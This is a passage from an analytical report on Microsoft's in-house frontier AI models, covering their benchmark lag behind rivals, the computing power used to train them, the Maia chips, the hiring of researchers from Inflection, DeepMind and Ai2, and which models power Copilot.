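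MAI Cyber 2 Flash is the exception, since Microsoft claims better quality and a far lower cost on the same test, CyberGymE2E. Microsoft also says that its speech-to-text model, MAI-Transcribe-2, leads on accuracy in independent tests by Artificial Analysis. In narrow fields like these, Microsoft may already be at the frontier. Neither result is strong evidence of general ability, though, and a rival whose business depends on its best general model has little reason to worry about losing a transcription ranking.

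### How many months behind

There is no single lag, because Microsoft's models are uneven. One way to estimate it is to find the earlier model that each result matches:

| Microsoft's result | Model it roughly matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, human preference (June 2026) | Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 4 months |
| MAI-Thinking-1, SWE-bench Verified, 73.5% | GPT-5, 74.9% (August 2025) | 10 months |
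| MAI-Thinking-1, GPQA Diamond, 84.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.0% (March 2025) | 14 months |
| MAI-Base-2, log-perplexity (October 2026) | Base of GPT-5.6 Sol (on sale by July 2026) | at least 3 months |
| MAI Code 2, coding (November 2026) | Opus 5.5, nearly (September 2026) | about 2 months |

The first row understates the lag because Sonnet 4.6 wasn't Anthropic's best model. The last row uses a coding test that Microsoft chose, and a developer can catch up on one kind of task faster than on all of them. The GPQA row probably overstates the lag, since scores in the 80s and 90s are bunched together and the test rewards knowledge that matters little to most customers.

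A reasonable central estimate is that Microsoft's large general-purpose models trail the leading released ones by six months at the end of 2026, with a range of about three to twelve. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on Microsoft's product list in November. If Microsoft turns MAI-Base-2 into a successor to MAI-Thinking-1 between January and April 2027, GPT-5.6 will have been on sale for at least six to nine months. The new model could beat GPT-5.6 if Microsoft has become much better at reinforcement learning, but could otherwise fall short. The lag would be longer if measured against models that leading laboratories are using internally and haven't released.

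The lag seems to be shrinking. In June, the better tests of finished models pointed to a lag of about ten months. But much of the evidence for the improvement comes from a base model and from coding tests that Microsoft selected, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

Six months is also a bigger gap than it used to be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, KIberblick reports. At that rate, agents from a developer six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. For a developer three months behind, the figure is a little over half, and for one twelve months behind, it is a tenth. A follower has to improve very quickly just to stay six months behind, and Microsoft seems to be improving at least that fast.

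### Whether any of it is new

The replication view fits the capabilities of nearly everything Microsoft has released. Any argument that Microsoft adds something has to be about how it builds models. Its three possible contributions are training without distillation, published methods and efficiency.

Microsoft excluded AI-written text from pretraining as far as it could, and MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first seeing examples of another model's reasoning. This is useful evidence that a newcomer can get this far without distilling other models, although DeepSeek had already shown in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. Microsoft also calls its data "clean", but most of the web text came from its own crawl of 1.2 trillion public pages, and Willison (2026) concluded that the model therefore has the same licensing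 problems as its competitors. Those problems make it harder for Microsoft to market the model to cautious businesses, but they don't contradict its claim that it avoided distillation.

The technical report is a better contribution. It describes failed runs, hardware faults and design comparisons that most leading laboratories keep secret. In one comparison, Microsoft tested a layout with experts in every layer against its own, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. The two needed similar numbers of operations, but Microsoft's layout reached the same quality in about 73 percent of the training time. Other developers can use that result immediately. Microsoft also learned from other developers, borrowing many of its other ingredients, including a pattern of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3 and compressed expert layers from Nvidia. Smaller developers will probably benefit most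 from the report, since OpenAI and Google may have found the same things years ago without publishing them.

Efficiency is where Microsoft could matter most, because a real fourfold advantage would let it make up for a smaller supply of chips. These are the recent claims:

| Model | Claimed gain in training efficiency | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 | 4 times | Base of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| MAI-Base-2 | 12 times | An unnamed DeepSeek model |
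| Magic's base model | about 50 times | DeepSeek V4 Pro Base |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 3.3 times | Kimi K2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.5 times | Kimi K2 |

The last three rows come from *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) by Magic, a small company that builds coding models. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about half the compute used for GPT-3, a 2020 model, at a cost of about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a run that beat every open base model it tested. The tests used unpublished code, recent research papers and new mathematics problems, and Magic acknowledges that it gave less attention to subjects such as local news and sport.

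Magic's figures imply that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro Base with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2, so Suleyman can't have been literally comparing the compute used to train the two models. If he had V4 Pro in mind, he must have meant that DeepSeek's methods would need twelve times the compute to get as good a result. That would be a remarkable improvement for Microsoft in a few months. MAI-Base-1 used slightly less compute than V4 Pro Base and came slightly behind it on all four of Microsoft's prediction tests, which suggests that the two companies were about equally efficient in the spring.

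Magic's scaling runs allow a rough check of Suleyman's numbers. In those runs, ten times the compute lowered the loss on unpublished code by 4 to 10 percent. Microsoft's score on OpenAI's code fell by 6.7 percent from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. On Magic's curve, that improvement would take 5 to 50 times the compute, but Microsoft used 3.8 times as much. Better methods and data would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.3 to 14. The tests and models differ, so this can't confirm Suleyman's numbers, but it suggests that Microsoft improved its methods and didn't just build a bigger model.

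Magic's result makes that improvement less distinctive. If a company that trains for a few million dollars can find a gain of more than tenfold, any competent team can probably find such gains at the moment, and OpenAI has presumably been finding its own. Its move from GPT-5.6's base to a model at 0.76 may have come as much from better methods as from more chips. Microsoft's fourfold advantage comes from comparing a model it finished in October with one that OpenAI must have finished by the summer, and methods improved everywhere in between. The advantage could be much smaller, or gone, against whatever OpenAI was training in October.

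## Where the computing power comes from

Microsoft needs chips that others also want, however efficiently it trains its models. Whether its program adds to the world's training compute depends on what would otherwise have happened to those chips.

### The size of one training run

By Le Monde Informatique's figures, MAI-Base-2's pretraining took about 14.6 million chip-hours (16,000 GB200 chips × 38 days × 24 hours). At an illustrative $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $73 million. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, put Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September at $45.2 billion. At that rate, the company spends $73 million every three or four hours.

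Microsoft describes its fleet to investors in gigawatts of power and doesn't give a number of chips. In July, Microsoft (2026) said it had added another gigawatt in three months and was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. If it doubles by adding a gigawatt a quarter, it started the two years with about 8 gigawatts and has about 12 now. The table assumes a GB200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 16,000 of them need 32 megawatts.

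| Compared with | Size | MAI-Base-2's run or cluster, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1's pretraining | 4.2 million chip-hours | 350% |
| Pretraining of GPT-5.6 Sol's base, if it took four times the compute | 58 million chip-hours | 25% |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s | Equal to 40,000 GB200s | 40% |
| Capacity Microsoft adds in a quarter | 1 gigawatt | 3% |
| Microsoft's whole fleet | About 12 gigawatts | 0.3% |

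The second row relies on Suleyman's claim to staff about OpenAI's compute. The fleet estimate is rough and includes data centres full of ordinary servers. But even if AI chips account for only a third of the power, the run occupied less than 1 percent of them, so it can't have taken much computing capacity from anyone else.

The final pretraining run uses only part of a laboratory's computing power. The largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used another 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated the model's attempts at tasks and 768 updated the model. Microsoft also has to run small experiments, repeat failed runs and test the results. MAI's total use over a year must be well above 14.6 million chip-hours, and may be several times that.

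Training's share of Microsoft's computing capacity could also grow very quickly if MAI keeps up with the thousandfold increase in frontier training compute that Suleyman expects within three years. A training run a thousand times the size of MAI-Base-2's would take 14.6 billion chip-hours. To finish it in 100 days, Microsoft would need about 6 million GB200s and 12 gigawatts, or roughly its whole present fleet. Better chips would reduce that a lot, but training's share would no longer be negligible.

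Nadella's plans sound cheaper. On the October earnings call, he said the goal was to match leading models within three to six months of their release, "at a fraction of the training cost" (Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). Suleyman's old off-frontier strategy had the same lag. If Nadella means it, MAI will take far fewer chips from other uses than Suleyman's forecast implies, and its work will look much more like replication.

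### How Microsoft divides new chips

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that the company first uses new GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to cover growth in its own products, mainly Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. It then supplies its research teams, including "many of the talented AI people we've been hiring", and Azure customers get the remainder. If Azure had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters, she said, its growth "would have been over 40" percent (Microsoft). Azure grew 39 percent in the latest of those quarters.

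Hood's figure for the gap is small, but it is only a lower limit. Microsoft's latest results imply that Azure's revenue was a little over $22 billion a quarter at the time, so a percentage point of annual growth was worth roughly $170 million a quarter. Microsoft therefore gave up at least that much in sales to supply Copilot and its researchers. Hood's figure doesn't separate the two uses, so it doesn't show how much of the lost sales was due to training.

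The order in which Microsoft allocates chips matters more than the percentage, because a research team that got only leftover chips would lose them whenever customers wanted more. At Microsoft, Azure customers get what is left. In April, Hood described the division less strictly, as a balance between Azure and "first party applications, R&D, and end of life server replacement" (Microsoft). But *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July, executives were telling Business Insider that compute was so short that Microsoft served Copilot before Azure customers, even while it raised cloud sales quotas by 30 percent.

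More money doesn't immediately fix this. In April, Microsoft planned about $190 billion of capital spending for 2026, but Hood attributed $25 billion of it to higher component prices. She expected shortages to last "at least through 2026". Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that she gave no estimate in July of when they might end.

In the latest statement, on 28 October, Hood said that customer demand still exceeded supply. Suppliers from whom Microsoft rents GPUs had delayed some deliveries until the first half of 2027. The spending forecast for 2026 was down to about $170 billion. A change in how Microsoft accounts for leases made up $15 billion of the reduction, and Hood attributed the other $5 billion to the delays.

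### Who goes without

In these conditions, a chip that MAI uses for training almost always has another use. Microsoft has customers waiting, so it would be buying every chip it could get even if MAI didn't exist. MAI has changed how Microsoft uses its chips, leaving less computing power for whoever was next in line, but it probably hasn't made Microsoft take many more chips from the rest of the world.

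OpenAI is better protected than most from losing chips to MAI. It accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed contracts in January, and Hood said that GPU contracts with some of the largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft can't easily move those chips to MAI for a bigger training run.

In the quarter to September, Microsoft got more work out of its existing GPUs and assigned the extra capacity to customers of Foundry, its service for building applications on AI models. Those customers mostly run finished models, so the GPUs that MAI trains on would probably otherwise have been used to run models for businesses rather than to train a rival's next model.

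This supports the view that Microsoft adds another racer more than the word "displacement" suggests. Moving chips from running models to training them increases total training compute, even though total compute stays the same. Businesses would face slower service or higher prices as a result.

But the AI laboratories also want more computing power than their existing contracts provide, and Microsoft is turning some of that business down. In October 2025, Nadella told investors that each time Microsoft refused some business, he felt better the day after, and that "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability" (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). A year later, he said that selling a lot of capacity to four customers was "not a business as far as I'm concerned", though Microsoft might sell large customers some if the price was right. A laboratory that Microsoft refuses can try Amazon, Google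 or Oracle, but those companies buy from the same chip makers, so the laboratory may have to wait or train a smaller model.

Nadella has reasons to refuse that are unrelated to MAI, since he wants many customers and good prices. So even here, MAI is responsible for only some of the chips a rival doesn't get. Under the funding baseline, where Microsoft would have put the same resources into OpenAI, OpenAI would lose nearly all of them. But it is doubtful that Microsoft would have given OpenAI many of the chips MAI now uses, because it gives priority to Copilot and Nadella is reluctant to depend on a few buyers.

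### Whether in-house demand creates new supply

The supply of chips can grow over several years. Shortages raise prices, and high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories and power companies to add generating capacity. A cloud company also takes less risk when it builds a data centre it can use itself, because it doesn't need to find a customer first. MAI's demand could therefore eventually add compute that nobody would otherwise have built.

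Microsoft doesn't need MAI to justify more data centres, because it already has more customers than it can serve. In-house training is also currently far too small to be the reason for construction on this scale. MAI's largest pretraining run used 32 megawatts, while Microsoft was adding about a gigawatt a quarter.

MAI's demand for computing power would matter more if outside demand fell. An analyst asked Hood in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She answered that it could slow its purchases of chips, and that its own products also use the capacity. Nadella added that "all of us" were reading about 1873, the year of a financial panic that followed a boom in railway building. Because MAI can always use more chips, it could give Microsoft some protection against overbuilding. That could make Microsoft more willing to build for OpenAI, since MAI could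 take over some of the machines if OpenAI needed fewer than it ordered.

Any effect will take time. In January, Hood called the large Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin "multiyear deliveries". Through 2027, MAI's main effect will probably be to reallocate Microsoft's compute. It should add to the total later if its training grows as Suleyman predicts.

### What the Maia chip does

Microsoft's own AI chip may not get it around the shortage. Microsoft's January 2026 announcement, *Maia 200*, described the chip as an accelerator "built for inference", meaning that it runs finished models. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reported that Microsoft was already using it for Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot. By July, the chip was running both OpenAI's models and MAI's.

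These are Microsoft's published results:

| Chip | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 30% more performance per dollar | Latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet |
| Maia 200, running MAI models | 1.4 times the performance per watt | Nvidia's GB200 |
| Maia 200, in Teams and Copilot | Up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt | Not stated |
| Maia 300 | 40% more tokens per watt | Leading GPU-based systems |

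The comparison with the GB200 is the most informative, because Microsoft AI named both the rival chip and the model it optimised for the test, MAI-Thinking-1. It also shows an advantage of owning the model, since Microsoft can design its chip and model together. The figure of 1.7 is harder to use, because "up to" refers to the best case and Nadella didn't give the average. None of these results is about training, and Microsoft trained both MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia's chips.

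Maia could still affect training indirectly, because moving Copilot onto it would free Nvidia chips for training or for customers. Microsoft announced the Maia 300 on 12 October and may deploy more than a million of the chips in 2027 for its internal AI services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reported that they would draw several gigawatts and become the main hardware for running AI in Microsoft's products.

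If the 40 percent claim is right, 3 gigawatts of Maia 300s would do as much work as 4.2 gigawatts of GPUs. The 1.2 gigawatts saved could power more than 35 clusters the size of the one that trained MAI-Base-2, much more than MAI's training has used so far. But Microsoft hasn't deployed the chips yet, and most of the gain doesn't depend on the frontier program, because a chip designed for inference would save money even if Microsoft served only OpenAI's models.

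The shortage also partly limits Maia, because making it takes advanced chip factories and high-speed memory that Nvidia and other chip designers also want. If Microsoft makes a million extra Maias with some memory that would otherwise have gone into Nvidia's chips, the world gains fewer than a million AI chips.

### Chips that cheaper models release

Training a model takes compute once, but serving it takes compute for as long as people use it, so a model that needs less compute to serve can eventually save as much as its training used. Hood said in April that the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was "free to us for a long time", so replacing an OpenAI model with an MAI model in Copilot saves mostly on chips.

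Suppose, with invented numbers, that Copilot needs 200,000 chips and that MAI models begin to handle a quarter of its work with half the chips that work now requires. That would free 25,000 chips, enough to offset the 14.6 million chip-hours of MAI-Base-2's pretraining in about 24 days. Offsetting the rest of MAI's research would take longer.

Microsoft has reported large savings of this kind. In July, Nadella said that MAI-Voice-2-Flash had cut GPU costs by 89 percent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and that MAI-Image-2.5 had cut them by up to 84 percent in PowerPoint. At 89 percent, a task that used to take 100 chips takes 11. But voice and images are specialised jobs, and he didn't say how many chips they had used before. In October, he reported a saving of only 18 percent per scan from a security model that by then handled over 40 percent of the scans in one of Microsoft's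 tools.

Most of these savings come from small models, which Microsoft might have built without any frontier ambitions. The savings may become more closely tied to its frontier work, since Nadella said that MAI-Base-2 would be the basis of upcoming models for reasoning, code and security. MAI-Base-2 has more than twice as many active parameters as its predecessor, so it will cost more to serve, and Microsoft will probably need smaller versions to get the large savings.

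Lower costs don't guarantee spare chips, either. Daily users of Copilot rose by nearly 50 percent in the quarter to September, and the number of tasks it automated had nearly doubled since July. Copilot could use all the capacity that cheaper models free up. If Microsoft instead sells that capacity to Foundry customers, some will run OpenAI's models on it and some will run MAI's. The savings speed up frontier progress only if Microsoft or another laboratory uses them for larger training runs or more research, and Microsoft hasn't promised to do that.

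### What Microsoft hasn't disclosed

The biggest gap in the public accounts is how much of its computing power Microsoft reserves for MAI. Hood has given the order in which Microsoft fills requests but not the amounts, and in July the company gave no new figure for how it divides capacity between its own products and its largest customers. Nadella describes the fleet as "one pool", which Microsoft reallocates as demand changes, so the company may not have a stable figure to give.

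Operating expenses offer a rough sense of scale. In the September quarter they were about $900 million, or 6 percent, higher than a year earlier, and Hood named research compute and talent as the main causes. At $5 an hour per chip, $900 million would pay for about 80,000 chips running all quarter. The actual number could be higher, because savings elsewhere could have offset part of a larger increase, or lower, because some of the money went on salaries and the research budget covers all of Microsoft.

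Outsiders also can't tell whether MAI trains on any of the GPUs that Microsoft rents from other companies. If it does, it may be competing directly with laboratories that would have rented the same machines. If it trains only in Microsoft's own data centres, it competes mostly with Azure customers.

The most useful disclosure would be the chip-hours MAI uses each quarter, with training and research counted separately from serving, alongside the totals for Copilot, the outside AI laboratories and other Azure customers. If MAI's total rose while the laboratories' total fell, that would suggest MAI was taking computing power from them, particularly if Microsoft also disclosed which of the laboratories' requests it had refused or delayed for lack of chips. Determining whether MAI adds to supply would require the demand forecasts behind the data centres Microsoft has approved since October 2025.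 If those forecasts would have justified the same data centres without MAI, its training has created no new capacity.

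## Where the researchers come from

Researchers are easier to track than chips because many announce their new jobs and journalists report when well-known ones move. But much has been published about senior people and almost nothing about everyone else. The table lists the groups for which someone has published a number or named the previous employer.

| Previous employer | When | How many | Best-known people and their roles at Microsoft |
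|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Nearly all of about 70 | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of MAI; Karén Simonyan, chief scientist |
| Google DeepMind | December 2024 to February 2025 | 7 | Dominic King, health; Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos, audio |
| Google DeepMind | By July 2025 | At least 24 | Amar Subramanya and Adam Sadovsky, corporate vice-presidents |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | By November 2025 | No count | Nobody named |
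| Allen Institute for AI | From March 2026 | At least 10 | Ali Farhadi, now head of the Superintelligence Team |
| Microsoft Research (internal transfer) | September 2026 | About 50 | John Langford, who has since left |

The July 2025 count may include some of the seven who came earlier.

### Inflection and the merger ruling

Inflection's staff were already building large models when Microsoft hired them. Their latest, Inflection 2.5, ran Pi, a free companion chatbot. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million to license the startup's technology, and Inflection used the money to repay investors. Fortune (2024) questioned why Microsoft wanted Suleyman's expertise when it already had OpenAI's. It cited a Bloomberg report that Nadella told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the hiring only the day before it was announced.

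Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the deal in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote in *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of “Acquihire” Transactions* (2024) that no competition authority had previously published a decision on an "acquihire", in which one company hires another's staff instead of buying the company.

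The authority first ruled that hiring people can count as a merger, because AI products soon go out of date without a skilled team to develop them, which makes the team the core of the business. Microsoft had also licensed Inflection's intellectual property and paid the company and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. With the people and the licence, Microsoft could carry on with Inflection's plans.

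The authority then assessed the deal against conditions just before it and found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, and its share was below 5 percent and wasn't growing. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection. Some competitors described Inflection as one developer among many, and others didn't know it well enough to comment. One witness, whose name the authority withheld, said other teams could have developed the same products.

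So the field lost a minor developer. But the authority was assessing what customers would lose if Inflection stopped competing, and had no reason to assess how good a developer Microsoft might become. For this decision, it also treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's own. That made sense in 2024, but it kept the authority from considering this report's question, whether the new team would make Microsoft a competitor of OpenAI.

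The authority expected Inflection to have serious trouble winning customers. Without the deal, Inflection's staff would probably still have kept building large models, either there or at other laboratories if the money had run out. Microsoft therefore added few people to the field in 2024. But it gave an existing team much more money and a secure future, which could easily matter more than the headcount.

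### Google DeepMind

Microsoft's largest known group of recruits from a leading laboratory came from Google DeepMind. Verdict cited a Financial Times count of at least 24, and *Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot* (Jackson, 2025) cited a similar count from CNBC. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google and led engineering for its Gemini chatbot, and Sadovsky had been there for almost 18 years.

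Earlier recruits had more specialised jobs. King and three colleagues joined in December 2024, and King now runs Microsoft's AI health unit, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*. Dyos (2025) reported in *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google* that Tagliasacchi and Borsos had led work on Google's tool for turning documents into podcasts. Microsoft's speech models are now among its most competitive.

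These people would most likely have stayed at Google otherwise, so their moves shifted effort from one frontier developer to another. Some moves may have reduced frontier work. CNBC's anonymous source said the 24 were joining the group responsible for consumer products such as Copilot and Bing, and at least one was a product manager. But Subramanya wrote that his new colleagues were building "state-of-the-art foundation models".

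DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff from joining rivals for up to a year on full pay, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft poaches 24 AI stars from Google to supercharge Copilot*. Researchers contribute nothing to either company while they wait. Nobody has reported how many of Microsoft's recruits had to wait.

DeepMind employs several thousand people, so losing 24 can't have slowed it much unless they were unusually important. Apple announced in December 2025 that it had hired one of them, Subramanya, about half a year after he joined Microsoft.

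### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It is one of the few developers that publish their models' training data, code and evaluation tools along with the weights, so outsiders can rebuild and study the models.

In March 2026, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. Two research leaders came with them. Hanna Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo, Ai2's main language model, and Ranjay Krishna had led Molmo, which also handles images. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington. GeekWire later identified six more recruits, bringing the total to at least ten, including the core of the OLMo team. A Microsoft spokesperson said the group was working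 on the Superintelligence Team's main mission and on post-training, the stages after pretraining. Post-training was the part of MAI-Thinking-1 that most needed improvement.

If these researchers would otherwise have stayed at Ai2, their move is the clearest case of Microsoft adding people to frontier development. Ai2 was training good open models, but it couldn't afford to compete with the largest labs. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, called the cost of open research at extreme scale "extraordinary".

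Staying at Ai2 may not have been a realistic option, though. Hilf said Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions. People familiar with Ai2's finances told GeekWire that its main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions, was moving away from yearly budgets and expected to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The foundation said Ai2's work and mission hadn't changed. Farhadi would probably have joined some frontier company anyway, in which case Microsoft mostly just hired him before another one did. It is harder to say whether the engineers who followed him would have done the same, since none of them has publicly described the alternatives.

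Any university or startup could use the data and code from Ai2's OLMo, whereas outsiders can't rebuild a model from a company's technical report, even one as detailed as Microsoft's. Ai2's loss of researchers therefore probably hurts small developers and academics more than it slows OpenAI or Google. Ai2 hasn't given up on open models, and it has brought a new computing cluster online as part of a $152 million project backed by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation.

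### Who left, and how large the team is

MAI's largest recent intake came from inside Microsoft. AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research laboratory, joined MAI on 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. The laboratory was known for its small Phi models and for AutoGen, a system for building agents. By early November, Microsoft had dissolved the group of about 50 people. Its leader, John Langford, and several founding researchers left the company, according to *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research* (O'Shei, 2026).

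In O'Shei's summary of Langford's account, MAI's leaders wanted to collect more data and add computing power, while the group wanted to pursue new model designs. Langford thought some of these designs could halve the computing power needed for the same capability. He left over this dispute, and the account gives only his side. If it is accurate, it supports the replication view, because a laboratory that mainly scales up known methods is less likely to find something its rivals haven't. It would also make the large efficiency gains Suleyman claims for MAI-Base-2 somewhat surprising, though a company can improve its data and training methods without changing its basic model design.

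Microsoft hasn't published the size of the Superintelligence Team. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) puts the Copilot organisation at 11,000 people, but Suleyman no longer runs it, so that figure doesn't help estimate the size of his team. The published counts of outside hires add up to a little over 100, without subtracting departures, and some of those people went to health or consumer products. But two of the counts are minimums, and nobody has counted the recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most hires never make the news, so the team could be several times larger than these counts imply.

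### What happens to the empty desk

When a researcher leaves, the old employer usually hires somebody else, which economists and career advisers call replaceability. DeepMind therefore loses only the difference between the departing researcher's work and that of the next best candidate, plus whatever goes undone while the job is vacant.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the whole frontier. Suppose a DeepMind researcher adds 100 units of progress a year, and Microsoft hires that person into a new job. Half the researcher's time at Microsoft goes into rebuilding what other laboratories already have, so only 50 units a year are new. DeepMind finds a replacement after six months. The replacement comes from a university job that added nothing to the frontier and now adds 80 units a year.

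In the first year, the two researchers produce 50 + 40 = 90 units, which is 10 fewer than if nobody had moved. After that they produce 50 + 80 = 130 a year, or 30 more. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming that an Ai2 researcher's published work adds 20 units a year to other developers' progress and that Ai2 doesn't fill the vacancy.

| Case | Without Microsoft's hire | First year | Later years |
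|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind researcher, replaced from a university | 100 | 90 | 130 |
| DeepMind researcher, never replaced | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ai2 researcher who would have stayed | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Ai2 researcher who would have joined OpenAI, which hires from a university instead | 100 | 90 | 130 |

In the first row, the long-run gain comes entirely from the university researcher, whose new job no newspaper reported. DeepMind might instead hire from OpenAI, which would then have a job to fill. The chain of vacancies ends when a laboratory hires someone from outside frontier work or leaves the job empty. A famous person changing employers is therefore a poor measure of what Microsoft adds. A better one is whether the number of people doing frontier research rises by the number of jobs Microsoft creates.

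With these numbers, the move speeds up the frontier in the long run only if the replacement adds more than 50 units a year. A large laboratory with thousands of applicants can probably find such a replacement for most of its engineers. It is less likely to find one for the handful of people who choose its research direction, or for a group that has learned to work together. Ai2, for example, can advertise ten vacancies, but it can't quickly hire another team that has built several generations of OLMo.

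If Microsoft had funded OpenAI instead, OpenAI could have created the extra job. The DeepMind researcher would then have spent no time rebuilding OpenAI's methods, and the long-run total would have been 180 units instead of 130. Microsoft's hiring probably adds to frontier research, after a slow start, if the alternative was only buying models, but it probably adds less than paying for the same jobs at OpenAI would have.

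### Whether Microsoft raised the price of researchers

Most of what outsiders know about Microsoft's pay comes from documents leaked to Business Insider. Jackson (2025) reported in *Microsoft’s Leaked Pay Data* that the documents listed 2025 salaries above $400,000 for the most senior engineers, with nearly $2 million of stock on joining. Over four years, the salary and joining stock come to about $3.6 million, before annual bonuses and further stock.

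Meta was offering far more that year, with some packages reportedly reaching $300 million over four years, about 80 times as much. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, bonuses worth $1.5 billion, though Meta disputed the figure. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also hired four OpenAI researchers on one Friday in June. No comparable group is known to have left OpenAI for Microsoft. Fortune (2025) gave the number of the Superintelligence Team's first recruits from rival laboratories only as "several".

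In August 2025, Microsoft had a list of the Meta engineers and researchers it most wanted and was making multimillion-dollar offers, according to *Microsoft Targets ‘Critical AI Talent’ from Meta to Dominate Next AI Breakthroughs* (Ticong, 2025). TipRanks, summarising the same leaked documents, adds that recruiters were told to match Meta's pay for top candidates. But in December, Suleyman told Bloomberg that he didn't think anyone was matching Meta's offers, and that Microsoft would hire more slowly and selectively (The Hans India's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman Rejects Mega Bonuses, Bets on Culture-First AI Hiring*).

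These accounts conflict if "match" covers every offer Meta made. More likely, Microsoft was willing to match offers of a few million dollars but not a few hundred million. It may also have changed its mind between August and December, and Suleyman had an obvious reason to say publicly that he wouldn't pay such sums.

On the added-racer view, rivals will pay more to keep the people Microsoft wants, but there is no documented case of this. OpenAI did revise its pay in 2025, but Windows Central attributes that to Meta's recruiting. Fortune (2025) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wouldn't match poaching offers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google's Talent Pool* attributes the DeepMind recruits' moves to a startup-like culture, an explanation Microsoft would also prefer. The clearest influence on pay is in the other direction, with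 Meta's offers affecting Microsoft's.

Counter-offers are usually private, so Microsoft could still have raised pay without anyone reporting it. Microsoft's few million dollars make no difference for a researcher Meta is determined to hire, but most researchers never get one of Meta's largest offers. If Google and Microsoft are the only bidders for an experienced engineer, Google has to beat Microsoft's offer. Any such effect would be widest among good engineers who aren't famous, and their pay is the least likely to leak.

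## How rivals responded, and what earlier entrants did to the field

Microsoft decides which company's models run Copilot, so if MAI were taking much business from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would probably start there.

### Which models run Copilot

For years Microsoft used mainly OpenAI's models for the AI features in Office. In September 2025 it decided to pay for Anthropic's as well, as Holmes reported in *Microsoft to Buy AI From Anthropic in Partial Shift From OpenAI*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a later account of the decision by The Information. Customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed buying Anthropic's models, which he says was "heresy" at the time because Microsoft could use OpenAI's at no extra cost. He persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's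 models did better Excel maths and made better-looking slides.

By June 2026, Microsoft had switched on Anthropic's Claude models by default for business customers. But the models weren't available in every feature and hadn't replaced OpenAI's as the standard choice, according to *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026). Then OpenAI's models caught up, and Lamanna had Copilot's agent mode rely on them more because they are free to Microsoft. Even so, Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, Parekh writes.

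MAI's models handled a tiny share of Office's AI requests in the summer. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, citing Bloomberg, reported tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. Copilot had over 30 million paid seats in July, so if each user made only ten requests a week, 50,000 requests would be less than 0.02 percent of the total. Microsoft moved features to MAI where its models were cheaper or made it easier to keep data in a particular country, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026). Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next, the French site Developpez reported in *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*.

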